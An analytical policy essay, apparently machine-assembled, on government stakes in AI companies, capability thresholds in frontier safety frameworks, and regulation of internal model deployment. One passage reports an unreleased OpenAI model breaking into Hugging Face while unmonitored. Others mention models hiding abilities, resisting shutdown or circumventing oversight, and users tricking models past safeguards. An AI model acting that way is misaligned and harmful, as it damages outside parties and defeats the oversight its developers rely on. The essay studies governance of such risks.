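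A large draw doesn't guarantee a large dividend either. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation committed $3.8 billion to the state for fiscal 2026, or roughly $5,100 per resident. The 2025 dividend was $1,000. Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers had abandoned the old dividend formula, which they widely considered unaffordable. Most of the draw now pays for public services, which still benefit Alaskans. If Congress divided the Sanders fund the same way, the $1,029 per person would become a check for about $200.

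### Warrants

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price. Suppose an AI company has a billion shares trading at $500, and the government receives warrants to buy another 100 million at $1,000. If the price rises to $3,000, the warrants are worth about $180 billion after dilution by the new shares. If the price never passes $1,000, they are worth nothing.

Warrants cost a company's owners much less than shares do unless the company becomes far more valuable, so they should be easier to negotiate. The public would share only in extraordinary gains. Universal Asset Owners describes a recent example, in which the Pentagon took a warrant and $400 million of preferred equity in MP Materials, a producer of magnets and rare earths.

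Warrants can produce cash quickly if someone wants to buy them. The US Treasury received warrants when it rescued banks in October 2008, and in July 2009 Goldman Sachs paid $1.1 billion to buy its own back. A company with little cash couldn't buy back its warrants, so the government might have to wait for other buyers.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation already holds a warrant tied to OpenAI's share price. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote that the Foundation held equity worth about $130 billion and would gain more if the company reached a valuation milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes OpenAI's condition that the share price has risen more than tenfold "after 15 years". Growth of 16.6 percent a year would meet that condition.

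As worded, the condition seems to rule out extra shares before late 2040, even if the price rises tenfold by 2030. It also seems to be all or nothing, so a ninefold rise would earn the Foundation no extra shares. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much equity a tenfold rise would bring. A public warrant should state the number of shares and let the government exercise it as soon as the price passes the threshold.

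Under Bores's plan, AI companies' valuations would have to jump for the warrants to be worth exercising, and workers would have to lose out for payments to begin. If valuations rose first, the government could build a reserve. If workers lost their jobs while competition kept AI companies' profits and share prices low, the warrants would be worthless when people needed the money, and the dividend would depend on Bores's proposed token tax and tax code changes.

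### Capital accounts

Anthropic wants to extend accounts like Trump Accounts to young adults entering the workforce and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Governments could fund them partly with shares in AI companies, and owners could withdraw money for retraining, moving or professional credentials. Anthropic places the accounts in its lowest unemployment tier because they "must start before disruption is visible", but acknowledges that they would not cushion job losses in the near term.

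Starting early lets the government deposit less because returns compound. At a return of 7 percent a year, an account needs about $12,200 today to hold $24,000 in ten years. If the government waits five years, it has to deposit about $17,100 to reach the same amount by the same date. Across 170 million workers, the difference is more than $800 billion.

That saving is smaller if the government borrows the money. At 4 percent interest, the $12,200 becomes a debt of about $18,000 after ten years, so the public is ahead by $6,000 rather than $11,800. Donated shares would avoid the interest but would tie workers' savings to a few AI companies.

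Legislators can redirect a national fund's income, as Alaska's did, but they would find it much harder to take money out of accounts in voters' own names. The disadvantage of accounts is that people could spend the money before they needed it most. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that governments may restrict how much of such capital people can sell. A strict limit would preserve the savings but could prevent a laid-off worker from paying the rent.

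### Effects on investment

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that a federal presence in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. The Center Square reports warnings that the Sanders bill would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage and drive some offshore. The bill would keep taxing a company that reincorporated abroad if more than half its owners stayed the same, or if it still had its management and significant business in the United States. This rule would do little to stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

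A truly one-time tax would affect future investment only through the fear that Congress might repeat it. But S. 4825 would also give the fund a free share for every new share a company later issued, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the fund and private shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from a new investor. If the company is then worth $110 billion, the fund's half is worth $55 billion and the new investor's stake is worth $10 billion. That leaves the original private shareholders with $45 billion, down from $50 billion.

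They would break even only if the $10 billion investment added $20 billion to the company's value. Many worthwhile projects would add less than that. Companies could borrow instead, but heavy debt is dangerous for a developer without reliable profits. Congress could solve most of this problem by letting the fund buy matching shares at the investor's price, or by letting the fund's stake shrink as others invest.

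Axios also raises the objection that diluting existing shareholders would hurt pension funds and people with retirement accounts. Some households would lose more in savings than they received in dividends. But most households probably wouldn't, because the richest tenth of Americans own most of the stock and everyone would receive the same dividend.

### The government as owner and regulator

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) points to the conflict between owning AI companies and regulating them. Suppose a safety agency considers a halt that would lower the companies' combined value by 10 percent. At the June valuations, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion and the dividend would fall by about $100 per person. Officials and voters would know this before the decision was made.

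The federal government already has a smaller version of this conflict, because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. S. 4825 would add some protection by requiring commissioners to sell their own AI holdings and forbidding the fund to rescue failing companies. The commission could also use its votes to promote safety, even at a cost to shareholders. A government that wanted only the income could take nonvoting shares, but it would still lose money when a safety rule lowered the share price.

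Donated shares create a different conflict. Сизов, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's offer was partly meant to keep good relations with the administration and reduce political backlash. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker suggests that Altman might also want government contracts. A small company that can't afford to give away 5 percent might reasonably wonder whether regulators would treat it as well as a donor. A law setting the same terms for every company would reduce the risk of such favoritism.

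### Legal challenges

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the constitutionality of S. 4825. They could argue that taking half the equity is a seizure of property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity, and a court would have to decide whether that description is correct.

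A long lawsuit would postpone all three dates if a judge blocked the transfer in the meantime. Donations and purchases at market prices would be much safer legally, but donations would probably be smaller and purchases would need public money. The government could also ask for warrants in return for something a company wants, such as a loan. It would have more bargaining power before the company became rich enough not to need the loan.

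### Stakes in companies that may not win

A government that bought shares in today's leading AI developers could lose money even if AI proves as important as expected. Other companies might have replaced those developers in ten years. Share prices could also fall, as the Congressional Research Service suggests by comparing the AI boom with canals, railways and the early internet, which transformed economies but attracted excessive investment before prices fell.

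S. 4825 partly addresses this problem by including suppliers and adding new companies as they pass $200 million in AI revenue. It would still miss gains that went to foreign developers or to ordinary companies that used AI to cut costs. OpenAI's fund would do better at capturing the second kind of gain, since it could invest in companies that adopt AI. The simplest alternative is a fund that owns a little of the whole stock market. It would already have a large stake in AI, because eight big technology companies with significant AI activities make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500's value. Diversification would reduce the payoff if one developer came to dominate the economy, but nobody would have to guess in advance which one.

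### Google DeepMind's assessment

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind dated July 9, rates eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. The essay is on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which the company launched in September. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) lists giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth among the institute's themes.

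These criteria favor different kinds of public stake. The Sanders fund would give the public the most control over AI companies, but it would be among the hardest to enact and carry out. Individual accounts are more feasible because a version already exists, but they would do little for someone who lost a job next year. Any stake in AI companies is worth much more if AI makes the companies' owners rich than if competition passes the gains to customers.

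A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses an automated, multi-agent method to assess 24 labor, welfare and tax policies. It recommends building on a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. For example, if someone with no earnings received $12,000 and the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earned $10,000 would receive $7,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000.

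A negative income tax could start paying soon after a person's earnings fell, without waiting for a company to declare a dividend or for the government to sell shares. A public stake might eventually provide the reliable funding it would need, but until then ordinary taxes and borrowing would have to pay for it.

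## Capability thresholds: what they measure and what they set off

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, so unlike most of the triggers so far, it can be met before AI affects profits, jobs or wages. It is usually part of what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay release or further development until they are. The promise to delay matters most, because without it a company could release the model on schedule and finish the safeguards later.

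METR, a research group that tests AI models, proposed policies based on capability thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published policies. Karnofsky proposes thresholds for six abilities: helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, helping a state with a modest weapons program make far worse ones, making persuasion much cheaper, strengthening such a state's cyber operations, speeding up the discovery or use of software flaws, and automating AI research. He leaves out dangers that a developer can remove quickly and cheaply, since the developer can do that without waiting for a trigger.

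### From a threat to a safeguard

A threshold for help with biological weapons starts with a description of who might use the model and for what. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each describe two levels.

| Company | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with potential harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse |
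| OpenAI | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering without a person |
| Google DeepMind | "Tracked": helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | "Critical": helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

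The columns don't match exactly. Google DeepMind's higher level still concerns people with modest resources, so it is closer to the other companies' lower level than to their higher one. Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" are also open to wide interpretation, and the choice of tests largely determines what they mean in practice.

OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026, for the High and Critical capability levels. It assumes that novices struggle mainly with laboratory work, especially the practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. In the four tests for the High level, the model therefore has to find out why an experiment failed or answer questions that usually only experienced people can answer. In the four tests for the Critical level, it has to predict the results of unpublished or withheld biology experiments.

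| Test | Level | Cut-off | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Errors in published lab procedures | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Unwritten practical knowledge | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Packaging of altered viral shells | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 |
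| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The scores in parentheses count every question that Astra declined as correct, because OpenAI assumes that it knew the answers. This assumption decides whether Astra passes the test of practical knowledge. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined 16 others, so it would pass the cut-off only if it knew the answers to at least 10 of those 16.

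That assumption provides a safety margin, but the cut-offs are less cautious. Three of the High cut-offs are set at a score that about one expert in five would beat. An adviser only as good as the average virologist, who scored 22 percent on the first test, could presumably help a novice too.

Google DeepMind builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. They should warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The size of the margin therefore depends on the pace of progress:

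margin = improvement per month × months until the next assessment

If scores rise by two points a month and the company tests every six months, the alert should come 12 points below the critical level. If scores rise twice as fast, the margin should be 24 points. Google DeepMind allows for faster progress by adjusting the alert thresholds or testing more often. Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because nobody could yet predict abilities well enough to justify it.

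The company then has to make a decision. OpenAI rated Astra High rather than Critical in biology because it passed three of the four High cut-offs with the adjustment and none of the Critical cut-offs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer have the final say on risk assessments. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

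The safeguards that a threshold triggers mostly limit what customers can do. Anthropic uses AI filters to check for dangerous requests and answers, lets vetted users bypass some of the filters, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and protects the model's weights from theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't hold up a model if the safeguards are ready on time.

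### Test scores and laboratory results

A model that can answer questions about failed experiments can't necessarily guide a beginner through an experiment. Karnofsky therefore suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one example, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Easier tests are still useful while models fail them, because a model that fails is probably far from the threshold. But passing them doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its High tests for roughly this reason.

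In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a limit eval by randomly assigning 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet by mid-2025 a leading model had outscored most of the experts on the virology test that OpenAI uses.

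High scores can therefore set off a false alarm. The novices may have asked the wrong questions, or understood the answers but lacked the manual skill to follow them. But the trial doesn't rule out a real effect. Only four or five people in each group finished, too few to detect anything but a very large difference, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The result also applies to models from mid-2025, which more capable ones had replaced by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. A test that follows people through weeks of laboratory work is more accurate than a set of questions but may be too slow to inform a decision about whether to release a model.

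### Computing power as a stand-in

Computing power is much faster to measure than ability. For a standard language model, the number of arithmetic operations in training is roughly:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. This is above the threshold of 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those for later fine-tuning.

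A developer can calculate how much computing a model's training will use before it starts, so a computing limit can apply before the model exists. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the limit. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its ability because training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. It would be just as capable but would fall below both limits. A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training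 total.

False alarms are also common, since a large model may contain little information about viruses. They are tolerable because neither law orders a halt on the basis of computing power alone. Both laws also allow criteria other than computing power. The Commission can designate a model below the EU limit, and California uses a revenue test to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

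### Weaker abilities as warning signs

Another way to gain time is to watch for abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, calls these "but for" skills and proposes arranging them in zones leading up to an unacceptable level of risk. Developers would report each new skill to government AI institutes as soon as they found it, and companies could strengthen their safeguards as a model moved from one zone to the next.

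For biological weapons, the precursors might include diagnosing failed experiments, planning a project that lasts months, and adapting a method to the equipment at hand. If all three are necessary, a model that lacks one can't do the whole job, so a trigger based on any one of them never goes off after the danger has arrived. But models may have one skill for years without having the others. If eight models in a row can diagnose failed experiments and only the last is dangerous, a trigger based on that skill gives seven false alarms.

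A precursor trigger can also miss the danger, because users have skills too. A graduate student who can already diagnose a failed experiment might need a model only for planning. The model would then be dangerous in the student's hands even if it lacked the precursor skill.

Precursors are therefore better suited to starting preparations than to stopping a release. A company could start building stronger security when the first precursor appears and wait for better evidence before delaying a model. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a tracked level that serves a similar purpose. It applies to significant risks at a lower level of ability and calls for proportionate safeguards. Karnofsky proposes a threshold for automating AI research partly as a warning, because a model that could do that might soon be able to automate research in other fields.

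### Thresholds crossed since 2025

Companies have treated several models as reaching their thresholds, often because they couldn't show that the models were below them.

| Date | Model | Judgment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out its threshold for biological weapons | Release with new filters and stronger security |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as High in biology | Release with extra safeguards |
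| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity | Release with safeguards against cyber misuse |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI judged it Critical in cybersecurity | Delay, then release with stronger safeguards |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic treated it as reaching the lower chemical and biological threshold | Continued use of the protections introduced in 2025 |
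| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic judged it below the higher chemical and biological threshold | No move to the wider protections for that threshold |

Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for help with such weapons. This threshold is a warning, not the critical level itself.

Anthropic announced its judgment on Claude Opus 5.5 in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* and its judgment on Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the judgment on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective.

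Astra is the best-documented case of a threshold delaying work. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of tests, the company concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day, OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. Detection therefore took days, compared with about four months for the Senate's unemployment trigger in the earlier example.

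By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It released the model to customers on September 3, 27 days after announcing the pause, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

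The threshold was only one reason for the slowdown. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks in response. Astra wasn't involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

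The breach looks like a failure of the threshold, since OpenAI had not yet judged any model to be Critical. A lower threshold might have helped, but so might applying existing safeguards more widely. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time of the breach and concluded that they would have prevented it.

Astra's case also exposed a gap in the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, noted that OpenAI had defined its Critical levels but had not yet specified the responses. The company had to work out many of them in August 2026, when it already had the model. The unemployment bill, by contrast, states in advance that workers get 13 more weeks. Google DeepMind may also choose its specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level. That lets engineers respond to the actual threat, but the company then decides how much safety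 is enough just when more safety would delay a product.

### Commitments loosened and tightened

Anthropic has changed its policy most often. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It also stopped naming tests in advance and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. This second change was reasonable because fixed tests can miss new dangers, though a company can slant an argument in its own favor more easily than a test score.

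In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first activated the security standard for its biological threshold, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that someone who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards is more likely than a thief to give large numbers of people an unguarded model. That may well be true, but the timing illustrates how easily a company can change a rule it wrote for itself.

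The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to release a model only if the model was well below the threshold or had the required safeguards. The current policy does not commit Anthropic to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. For the higher biological threshold, it recommends defenses that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as those of 2025 to a wider set of uses.

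Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures and it has to catch up with them. Both promises apply only to models that pass its threshold for automating AI research. For biological weapons, Anthropic promises safeguards but makes no firm promise to stop work if they fail, although it says it would strongly consider a pause. Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, when a company would be most tempted to continue.

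Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google DeepMind similarly allows itself to accept the risk of a release partly on the grounds that other public models are just as capable and have fewer safeguards. This is sensible for a single company, because filters on one model do little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for all of them. A law that binds every developer would avoid the problem, and Anthropic favors outside bodies that would judge each company's safety case.

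OpenAI loosened its framework in one area and has since tightened its practice in others. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company dropped its low and medium levels and began studying whether models could hide abilities or resist shutdown. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company also moved persuasion out of the framework, so one of the six dangers on Karnofsky's list no longer has a threshold there. After the events of August 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run like Astra's continues.

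Some of Anthropic's newer rules are stricter too. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. An outside reviewer must examine any report that omits important information and covers a model that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind has added its tracked levels and more protection against theft. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

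### Who is bound, and what happens on a breach

A company's own policy binds only that company, and only while the company keeps it. At Anthropic, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company must tell its board about any confirmed violation that involves a serious safety risk. It doesn't have to pay a fine or withdraw the model. When it found several lapses in its 2024 testing, it disclosed them and changed the rules it had found unclear or unworkable.

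California's law gives such promises some legal force. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic, with recent revenue of about $67 billion a year, takes in that much in about eight minutes. A developer can also revise its framework if it publishes the change and a reason for it. The EU's penalties are much larger, at up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Anthropic's size, the maximum would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale.

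Developers don't necessarily put all their thresholds in the documents the law covers. Anthropic handles California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) has done something similar with its Frontier Governance Framework, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current law. Regulators may therefore find the more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

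A contract can bind a company to another party. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. If OpenAI had stopped paying before then, Microsoft could have sued, but the public couldn't have, because it wasn't a party to the contract.

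### Why the thresholds don't pay the public

The Microsoft agreement is unusual because it ties money to a measure of ability, though the money would have gone to a company. None of the responses in Anthropic's table of thresholds is a payment. Crossing a threshold can still be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, but that spending doesn't support households.

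Companies wrote capability thresholds to prevent particular harms. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a filter reduces the danger, but sending money to every household doesn't. The tests also don't identify who has lost income or how much money they would need.

A developer may also still be losing money when its model crosses a threshold, so a windfall clause would collect nothing. A government could pay people from ordinary taxes instead, but if employers hadn't started using the model, the payments would begin before anyone had lost a job to it.

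A test of whether AI can do ordinary paid work would be more relevant to incomes than a test of its virology skills. It could give a government time to set up a payment system before unemployment rose. Officials would still need employment or income records to decide whom to pay.

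## When frontier AI is used inside the company first

A developer's staff can start using a new model as soon as it works, often months before customers get it. Misuse filters take time to build, and employees can work without most of them. Some safety rules lengthen this period. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The company's researchers can go on using a model during such a pause.

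Companies may also have a more powerful version of a model than their customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often internally use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. A company can also let an internal model read its private code or launch training runs, which it would never allow a customer's chatbot to do.

The most valuable use of a frontier model inside the company is building the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

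A rule that applies on release can therefore take effect too late. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, immediately uses it for research and releases it in July. If the model doubles the pace of research, the company makes a year's worth of progress before the rule applies, and it may have nearly finished a successor. Accidents can also happen before release. In 2026, an OpenAI model that had no customers broke into Hugging Face.

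### What starts each legal duty

Kwon and Casper compare the EU's AI Act and its code of practice with the California and New York laws on frontier AI, as they stood in January 2026. Different events start different duties:

| Event | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to outsiders | Detailed report on the model | Public report on the model | Public report on the model |
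| Internal use | Risk assessment, if the Act covers the model | Review of risks when deciding on "extensive" use | Same as California |
| Passage of time | No fixed interval; updates when abilities change materially | Confidential summary of internal risks every three months | Same as California |
| Serious incident | Report, even for an unreleased model | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |

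Both states shorten the last deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU AI Act would cover most internal models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. But a company can also put an AI system into service for its "own use", and a recital, one of the Act's explanatory passages, treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. Staff usually connect a model to tools and company data before they use it for real work, which would make it part of such a system.

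The same recital has an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research model qualifies because engineers could have built the next product without it, but a regulator could reply that the research exists to produce that product. The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that exemption shouldn't cover a model that speeds up commercial development.

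California and New York both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers can wait until release to publish the public report. Both states do require large developers to assess the dangers of internal use, including a model getting around the company's oversight. But neither law defines "extensive" internal use, so in practice the developer decides what counts. It might be 500 employees using a model every day, or one employee running 10,000 copies overnight.

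New York requires large developers to register every two years, so officials know which companies to ask, but not which models those companies have. Officials learn more from the three-month summaries, but these contain the company's conclusions rather than its test data. If AI doubles the pace of research, each summary would have to cover what used to be six months of progress.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document, interprets these duties narrowly. It covers models released externally, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. It might not cover an internal model that made research five times faster without circumventing oversight.

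The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know that a model existed before they could ask for it, and the bill would ban only the release of models that don't comply.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could instead start when a company relies on a model for important work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. These conditions match the danger well, but regulators would depend on the company's description of what it was doing. Alternatively, regulators could limit the total computing a company may use to run a model before an outside assessment. That limit would be easier to check and would catch the 10,000 copies, but it would miss a single copy with permission to change the company's security settings.

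### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI has a capability threshold that can apply before a model is released, because it concerns what the model does for AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) classifies a model as Critical for self-improvement if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

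OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it judged Astra Critical, though for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement.

The wait built into the lagging indicator is longer than it looks:

progress before the trigger fires = pace × months the pace must last

If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate (5 × 6) before the rule applied. It would have made six months' worth anyway, so the acceleration adds two years' worth. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a sped-up generation, so six or seven generations could pass in those six months. If "several months" means three, the total is 15 months' worth of progress.

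Even 30 months is too low, because the pace first has to climb to five times the old one. Suppose it rises steadily from one to five over a year and then stays there. OpenAI would make 36 months of progress during the climb and another 30 in the six months before the trigger fired. The trigger would therefore fire after 18 months, and after five and a half years of progress. Anthropic's comparable threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace. A company on the same path would reach it after three months, having made only four and a half months of progress.

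If the company's pace of progress leveled off at four times the old one, the lagging indicator would never fire, even though the company would be making what used to be four years of progress every year.

The leading indicator should make up for this by triggering earlier, but OpenAI names no test for it. A model might be far better than people at writing and debugging experiments but worse at choosing them, and the framework doesn't settle whether that counts as superhuman. AI could also transform research without being superhuman, since a hundred thousand copies of a fairly good researcher might be enough.

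A fivefold acceleration is also difficult to measure, because a "generation" has no fixed size. Even one of the trends that researchers understand best is known only roughly. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality about every 5 to 14 months.

OpenAI does have a reason to set a high threshold, since a halt is expensive and a company that stopped at every apparent acceleration would stop often. The framework also has a lower level, High, for a model that in effect gives every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That level calls for tighter security rather than a halt. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the change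 didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### A halt based on time horizon

A critic of the framework has proposed instead that developers should halt when an outside body judges that METR's 50 percent time horizon has reached two months. The critic chose two months because a good researcher working without AI might need about that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept.

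In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 percent. If *b* is 1 and the horizon is two months, the model succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take people half a month. The horizon is measured in the time people need, and the model itself might finish a two-month task in an afternoon.

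This trigger would be much clearer than OpenAI's and should fire earlier, because nobody has to wait for faster research to show up in several generations of models.

Its main weakness is measurement error. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The halt would come at a horizon of two months, or about 330 working hours. If horizons double every four months, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 puts the halt in September 2027. Starting from 66 hours puts it in November 2026, and starting from 5.3 hours puts it in February 2028.

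METR has since added longer tasks, but it isn't clear that this will keep up with the models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Timing three people on each of 30 two-month tasks would take 15 years of skilled labor, and the models would have improved by the time anyone had organized it.

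The trigger could also give a false alarm, because models do best at tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A model could pass the two-month mark in programming and still need people to decide which programs are worth writing.

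*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark projections with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the OpenAI ratio held at 50 percent, a model with a two-month horizon on the benchmark would have a horizon of only about ten hours on ordinary company work. Naam's projections convert scores from a different index into time horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap is still large enough to make a halt at exactly two months hard to defend.

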